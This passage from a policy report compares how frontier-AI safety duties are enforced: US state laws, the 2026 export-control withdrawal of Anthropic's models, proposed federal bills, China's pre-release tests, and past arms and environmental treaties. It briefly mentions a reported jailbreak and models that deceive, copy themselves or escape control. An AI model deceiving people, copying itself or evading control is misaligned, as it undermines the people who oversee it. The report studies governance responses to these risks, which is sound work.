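The first way is plausible for some of the Act's duties, because a developer that secures its weights or tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the AI Office has done so for its customers in every country. Christoph adds that regulators in countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom could build on the safety information that EU enforcement produces, if it is useful enough. But companies can easily separate markets when they release a model. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable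 regulation there, and released them elsewhere.

Governments have copied the EU's duties more readily than its penalties. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Brazil's 2018 data protection law is similar, but it caps fines at 2% of a company's turnover in Brazil and at 50 million reais (roughly €8 million) per violation. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's, it sets special safety duties for models above a compute threshold and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a frontier developer could earn in minutes.

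## National enforcement in the United States and China

Most developers that an international duty would need to cover are American or Chinese, so those two countries would do most of the enforcing. The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed state laws. In June 2026, the federal Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. China has had national rules since 2023, but its regulators designed them mainly to control what AI systems tell the public.

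### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. All three apply to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York first based its test for large developers on computing, then switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

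Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws cover any frontier developer whose models people in these states can use, wherever the developer is based. That includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. But a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under these laws, however capable it is.

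| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework, reports on new models | Safety framework, reports on new models | Safety framework, reports on new models, audit reports |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
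| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A company explains in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and governs itself. The company sets most of the standards, but it can be sued for ignoring them. A California Legislature analysis lists a company's failure to follow its own framework among the violations that carry a fine, and Illinois has a similar provision. This partly addresses a weakness of the Seoul commitments, under which nobody could rule on whether a company had broken its promises.

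A company can still weaken its framework without permission, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely. In February 2026 *Fortune* reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

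The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Californian developer that hid a theft from the EU's AI Office would therefore have had to report it in California only if it led to death or injury.

Illinois has the strongest means of finding a breach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state's annual audits come with rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and that the voluntary White House Accord has no such rules. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and send monthly updates to those who do. California protects whistleblowers and lets them sue over retaliation, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

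Illinois also starts the 72-hour period when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. California has a similar rule. The state laws are clearer on this point than the EU AI Act, which may not cover internal models.

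### What a $1 million fine can deter

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales, for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest company that the states can fine. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 26 minutes of sales. The EU could fine the same two companies up to $15 million and $600 million respectively.

If a company has a one-in-four chance of being penalised, a $1 million fine deters only breaches that gain it less than $250,000. For later violations in New York or Illinois, that threshold rises to $750,000. To deter a developer that would gain $200 million by hiding an incident, California would need to penalise it for 800 separate violations, while New York and Illinois would each need to penalise it for 268.

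The fine works better for duties that anyone can check, such as publishing a framework, because a company that fails to comply is almost certain to be penalized. Writing a framework is also cheap for a company of this size, and refusing would bring bad publicity. But the fine does little to make a company admit to an embarrassing incident, delay a profitable model or spend tens of millions on security.

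A finding against a company could cost it more than the fine if investors or injured people used the finding as evidence in their own lawsuits. But an attorney general has to win in court before a company is fined, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine itself and defend it in court later.

The revenue threshold also exempts smaller frontier developers from these fines, though they must still report incidents. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has almost no revenue could train a very dangerous model and owe no civil penalty under any of the three laws.

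### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June, the federal government imposed a much larger burden on a developer within days. Anthropic had announced in April that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order stated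 that its section on the framework did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells one exporter that it needs a licence without making a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Fable or Mythos from anywhere. Anthropic then withdrew both models from all its customers, including Americans.

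The government did not publish the letter. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The article criticised the government for acting without formal testing or agreed thresholds. Members of Congress asked Commerce what standards and evidence it had used, according to Rep. Liccardo's office.

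On 26 June, while the models were still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said the government had requested this and that it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Commerce ended the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. This conflicts with Digital Policy Alert's account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove,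 2026). It was unclear what the company had changed. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

### Was it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. The government decided which standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. After Anthropic's experience, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion.

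The government says that the framework is voluntary, as the order states, and that the export controls were a separate response to a security risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to one president holding this power in secret, especially while his administration was fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract.

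The critics are right about the practical effect, since two leading developers could not offer their models to the public until the government agreed. But under an ordinary licensing system, applicants would at least know what they had to prove. The government finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

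The episode shows that a government can impose a heavy penalty quickly. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose almost $500 million in sales if it had to withdraw the model for 18 days, nearly 500 times California's maximum fine. No court has to approve the withdrawal first, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies in court.

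Fast enforcement is valuable when a model is dangerous, but a secret standard is a poor deterrent because developers cannot avoid a breach if they do not know what counts as one. They can only try to please officials, who may care about things other than safety. Developers also have less reason to share evidence of a jailbreak if doing so may lead to an order to withdraw the model.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. They depend on the user's nationality, so the letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving an American criminal. The later framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A developer could therefore avoid it by publishing a model's weights, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

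### Three bills that would let the government block a model

Members of Congress have proposed three ways to put such a power into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would mostly leave developers free to release models unless the government stepped in. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, since revised, let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict models, including those used only inside a company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The July text, published by Trahan's office, also treated any theft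 of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require an independent organisation to evaluate an advanced model, and the government to approve it, before the developer could release it. The government could block a model by withholding approval, so delay would hurt the developer rather than the regulator.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills. They worry mainly about its timing, because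 the emergency power would begin almost immediately but most other measures would take 18 months.

None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce their proposals again. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but they will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

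### China's checks before public release

China already has a system of approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

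The company first tests its own model, following a technical document that a national standards committee issued in 2024. The document became the basis for a national standard the next year. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and invasion of privacy, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

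The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and can run its own tests on the model before passing the application to the national office. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were questioning models on politically sensitive subjects and that the process could take months. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of that year, and it publishes their names.

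A Chinese developer therefore has a clearer idea of what officials will test than Anthropic had in June 2026. But the tests are mostly about content. The 2024 document urges companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, yet sets no pass mark for any of them. The Interim Measures also exempt research and models that the public cannot use, so a developer can train a dangerous model and run it internally without filing.

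Separate rules on labelling took effect in September 2025. Services must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people. They must also identify the provider in hidden data in the file. Online platforms must look for this data and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. A provider can leave off the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility, but must keep a record for at least six months.

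### Penalties and enforcement in China

The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own. An early draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version dropped them. Regulators instead penalize violations under other laws, and where none applies they can issue a warning, order a correction or suspend the service. Under amendments in force since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

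Most known actions have been against small services. In 2024 officials in Chongqing ordered a company to stop offering access to ChatGPT without a security assessment. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against AI misuse. After the first stage, it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots, and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign's targets included unfiled services, tools for making fake nude images and unlabelled content. No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty for poor management of catastrophic risk.

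The case of Didi, a ride-hailing service, shows what the CAC can do to a large company. In July 2021, days after Didi sold shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app over illegal collection of personal data. The CAC published a detailed list of violations only a year later, when it fined Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). The app did not return until January 2023. Like the Commerce Department in 2026, the CAC imposed the most damaging penalty first and explained it later, though Didi waited 18 months and Anthropic less than three weeks.

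### What a common duty would require

The United States and China are not negotiating shared obligations on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but MacCarthy and Schonander advise limiting it to exchanging technical practices rather than seeking a binding treaty. Suppose the two governments nevertheless accepted a treaty requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents, including any theft of model weights or loss of control, within ten days.

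The United States would need two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and then probably a federal statute to apply it to companies. State laws would not be enough, because California's deadline is five days too long, its definition leaves out most thefts, and a company that avoided the three states' markets would have no duty. Congress could start from the definition in the July FRONTIER Act. Congress would also need to set fines that rise with a company's revenue, cover laboratories with little revenue, publish the grounds on which officials can withdraw a model, and provide a quick appeal to a court.

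California keeps incident reports out of its public records, according to a California Legislature summary of SB 53. That protects trade secrets and details that could help hackers, but a treaty would have to let officials share at least a summary of the reports with foreign governments.

China could change its rules faster, because the CAC and other ministries can issue measures without a vote in the legislature. It already requires network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, which would cover some thefts of model weights. It would have to add loss of control to the incidents that must be reported, extend the duty to training and internal use, and define these incidents by the danger they pose rather than their effect on public opinion.

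Outside checking would be harder for China to accept. Its Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, so the treaty would need a standing exception for whoever checked the reports. The CAC also answers to the Communist Party, and Chinese courts rarely overrule the CAC on sensitive matters. If the CAC protected a favoured developer, a foreign government would need its own evidence of any incident.

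Both countries would also have to cover open-weight models, which make up most of China's leading releases. Developers would need to complete any required safety tests before publishing the weights.

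## Nuclear, chemical, ozone and climate treaties: what their penalties achieved

Rival states have accepted common duties over dangerous technologies before, as the United States and China would for advanced AI. Governments have spent decades enforcing treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and pollution. Each of the four treaties discussed here had a party that seriously violated it or withdrew, and the penalties in response ranged from the loss of a vote to a ban on trade.

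### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five permanent members of the UN Security Council keep nuclear weapons. Every other party promises not to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not violate the treaty by building bombs.

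Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly audit nuclear material. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the operator's records. They aim to notice if a state diverts enough for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This method can miss a secret plant, as governments learned in 1991 when inspectors uncovered a large hidden programme in Iraq. The agency then drafted an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

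The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. The board can withdraw the agency's technical aid, but it has to turn to the UN Security Council for stronger penalties (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. It declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it said. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board found a breach on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

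North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it would have taken effect. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cut off most technical aid in June 1994, North Korea quit the agency. That October it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors from a US-led group. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it resumed its withdrawal from the NPT, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained.

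The board referred the case again, and the Council again took no action. It first imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the first referral. North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017, while the Council gradually banned most of the country's exports and capped its oil imports. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored these sanctions.

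The legal status of North Korea's exit is still in dispute. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. The dispute has made little practical difference, because North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

The inspectors caught the false declaration within months, but the penalty failed because it depended on the UN Security Council, where China could block or soften it, and because North Korea's leaders valued the bomb more than trade. Still, North Korea is the only country to have joined the NPT, left it and built nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty helped keep the number down, though American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also gave them less reason to build their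 own.

### Iran, inside the treaty and under attack

Iran remains a party to the NPT. An exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA confirmed violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits and extra inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions although, as Wasil and colleagues note, IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits.

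The 2015 Iran nuclear deal prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China called the step invalid.

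By then other states had already used force. In June 2025 the IAEA board voted 19 to 3, with Russia and China opposed, that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day and the United States joined nine days later, both without the Council's authorisation.

Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The UN nuclear agency cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. This uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard if Iran enriched it further. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. This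 November, Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed under the threat of further strikes.

The bombing destroyed much of Iran's programme but left inspectors knowing less about what survives. Iran may still leave the treaty. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the government in October as undecided. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reported growing calls to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. Other governments may conclude that leaving the treaty and building a bomb is safer than staying in, because the United States bombed Iran, which stayed in the treaty and had no bomb, but has not attacked North Korea, which left and built one.

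### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Each of its 193 parties must declare any stocks and destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared sites and commercial chemical plants. A party that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice. The accused cannot refuse it, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it. No party has ever demanded one, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and lead the accused to demand one in return.

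*Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the convention's graduated penalties. The Executive Council first gives the violator a deadline to comply. If the violator misses it, the conference of all the parties can suspend the violator's rights under the convention. For violations that threaten the convention's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures, and it must take especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

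Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), it joined under American and Russian pressure, to avert air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed in 2014 and destroyed. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

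Syria had not declared everything. A joint UN and OPCW team concluded that Syrian forces had used toxic chemicals in three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and that Syria was responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the team's renewal, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. In June 2018, the convention's parties got around the veto by voting to create an investigation team inside the OPCW, where no state can veto decisions.

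That team reported in April 2020 on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in two of them and chlorine on a hospital in the other, affecting at least 106 people. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons by the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2021). It was the organisation's first such suspension (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

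Syria's government had been willing to drop sarin on a town, so losing one of 193 votes at the OPCW was unlikely to deter it. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called the penalty largely symbolic, although it also sent a political signal. In November 2023 the conference went further and agreed on collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW, 2023). President Bashar al-Assad's government still did not correct its declaration.

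Cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and archives to inspectors. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 that Assad had declared (OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026)). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

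The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. The original decision required Syria to complete all three measures first, but 19 of 26 questions about its declaration were still open, as Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The parties had created an exception in November 2025 and specified that it set no precedent (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). It makes sense to reward a cooperative government, particularly one that overthrew the culprits, but a future violator may also hope to regain its rights through negotiation before it has fully complied.

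The threat of air strikes in 2013 achieved far more than the suspension did. It led Syria to give up most of its chemical arsenal within a year, although Assad kept part of it hidden.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every UN member state has joined. Developing countries got extra time, and since 1991 a Multilateral Fund, paid for by richer parties, has covered their additional costs of switching to substitutes.

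The protocol's strongest penalty applies to countries outside it. Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-parties, and the ban later extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Without this rule, a country could have stayed out, attracted the factories that others were closing and sold CFCs to the rest of the world. The ban left non-parties able to sell only to each other, a market that shrank as more countries joined. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and appliances, joined in 1992 partly for this reason. Non-parties that could show they were meeting the protocol's limits were exempt from the ban.

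Parties that fall behind go through a compliance procedure. Another party, the secretariat or the country itself can raise the problem with an Implementation Committee of ten parties. A country may not vote on the committee's recommendations about its own case. The full meeting of parties then decides whether to offer help, issue a caution or suspend rights under the protocol, including rights to trade and funding.

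In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Over Russia's objections, the parties allowed it to export the chemicals only to a few former Soviet states, while international donors offered money to convert its industry and close its factories. Aid tied to a credible warning led Russia to stop production at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

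The hardest case involved companies secretly breaking the law. Parties had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of the gas had risen by about a quarter after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then got staff at 18 Chinese companies to admit using it. In 2019 scientists using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

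China's government inspected foam factories, shut illegal plants, prosecuted some of those responsible and built up its own monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the increase. The parties pressed China for information but never imposed a penalty on it. They did not need to, because the government already accepted the ban and had little to gain from letting a few small factories make foam more cheaply. Public evidence from outside China also gave it a reason to enforce the ban quickly.

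### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set greenhouse gas limits for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Each country reported its emissions annually and expert teams reviewed the figures. A country that exceeded its limit could buy unused allowances from others. If it was still over its limit, an enforcement branch of ten people could declare it in breach.

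The penalty was a deduction from the country's allowance in the next period. For an excess of E tonnes,

deduction = 1.3 × E.

A country that exceeded its emissions allowance by 100 million tonnes would lose 130 million tonnes from its next allowance. It would also have to submit a plan for catching up and could no longer sell allowances. The extra 30% worked like interest on a loan, at about 5.4% a year over five years (1.054^5 ≈ 1.3).

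This design had several weaknesses. The violator took part in negotiating its next limit, so it could hold out for one generous enough to offset the deduction. It could also refuse a second limit, leaving nothing to deduct from. If it ignored the deduction, the only further penalty was another deduction. Binding penalties required an amendment to the protocol, which the parties never adopted.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above it. If it had exceeded its limit by 140 million tonnes in each of the five years, which is roughly where it stood, it would have been 700 million tonnes over and lost 910 million tonnes from its next allowance, more than a year and a half of its permitted emissions.

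In December 2011 Canada gave one year's notice that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying would have meant spending 14 billion Canadian dollars on allowances. The exit took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended, so the enforcement branch never judged Canada's total emissions, and Canada faced no penalty beyond criticism.

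The smaller penalty, suspension from emissions trading, worked better. The enforcement branch suspended Bulgaria in June 2010 because of faults in how the country measured its emissions. The suspension stopped Bulgaria from earning money by selling its surplus allowances. Bulgaria fixed the problems, and the branch lifted the suspension in early 2011.

### Do violators need help or penalties?

Two groups of scholars disagree about what cases like these show. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches happen because the rules are unclear, the state lacks the money or skill to comply, or change takes time. They thought a treaty body should clarify the rules, publish information, offer help and keep talking to the violator, because sanctions are expensive and states seldom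 use them.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that high compliance may only show how little most treaties require. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the deterrence condition p × F > G, a deeper treaty raises G, the gain from cheating, so the expected penalty p × F has to rise too. In a shallow treaty G is close to zero and states comply even if F is zero, so their compliance is not evidence that a deep treaty could do without penalties.

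Canada fits this reply well. It understood its limit and was rich enough to meet it or buy allowances, but it judged the cost too high. Every country that stayed in Kyoto and had a limit for the period met it, counting purchased allowances. That record excludes Canada, which left, and the United States, which never joined. It includes former Soviet-bloc countries whose emissions had collapsed with their industries in the 1990s, before the limits existed.

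North Korea and Assad's Syria also understood the rules and had enough help to comply, so their violations show that assistance alone cannot stop a determined violator. They do not show whether a quick and heavy penalty would have worked, because the penalties the two states faced came late or did them little harm.

Syria since the fall of Assad supports Chayes and Chayes, because the new government wants to comply but struggles to. The OPCW has listed the equipment, expertise and training the government lacks, and 75 undeclared gas cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone had secured them. According to Abdulghany, the OPCW estimates that it will need an extra €12.3 million for the work in 2027. The right response to Syria changed from pressure to assistance when its government changed, even though the treaty was the same.

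The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence for the assistance view, because it required nearly complete elimination of major industrial chemicals and parties largely complied. But parties that rejected its terms also risked losing their trade in those chemicals, so the protocol cannot show that aid works without a threat. Its record does show that a penalty can be effective even when parties almost never have to use it.

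### Leaving to avoid the penalty

All four treaties allow exit, with different consequences.

| Treaty | Notice | What a party loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months, with reasons | Nuclear trade with suppliers that require inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days, with reasons | Trade with parties in the most dangerous controlled chemicals |
| Montreal Protocol | One year, after at least four years under its limits | Trade with parties in controlled chemicals, plus any aid |
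| Kyoto Protocol | One year, after at least three years | Emissions trading |

A longer notice period would not have kept Canada in the Kyoto Protocol, because it lost almost nothing by leaving. A country that leaves the Montreal Protocol faces the trade ban on non-parties, so leaving brings a penalty instead of avoiding one. North Korea had little nuclear trade to lose by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Assad's Syria stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention while violating it, probably because leaving would have revived the threat of US military strikes that had led it to join.

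Treaty drafters cannot simply forbid withdrawal. Finke argues that states prefer agreements they can leave, especially on AI, where their view of the risks and benefits may change quickly. A state that feels trapped may also stay and cheat, which is harder for others to detect than an open withdrawal.

### What carries over to AI

Several proposals for AI treaties borrow from these regimes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the nuclear and chemical treaties among the models for a system that could halt dangerous training runs. Wasil and colleagues studied five security agreements to draw lessons for AI, and they put verification first. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, as a warning. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people.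 Western governments learned the programme's scale only from scientists who defected, the first in 1989.

They also advise reserving places in any new institution for the leading AI powers, as the IAEA does for countries with advanced nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but drafters should not give them a veto as well. The IAEA board decides by majority vote, so it was able to find Iran in breach. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, makes every decision by consensus, so Russia has been able to block updates to the control lists and the other members cannot expel it.

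Another lesson is that an AI body could offer its members access to safe and useful AI, as the IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear technology. Bulgaria's case suggests a further reason to share benefits, which is that an institution can withhold them. Wasil and colleagues leave open how far an AI body should rely on the Security Council for enforcement. The record of the nuclear and chemical treaties is a reason to rely on it as little as possible. An AI treaty could make penalties start automatically after a finding of breach and stop only if the parties vote to lift them, as the 2015 Iran deal did with UN sanctions.

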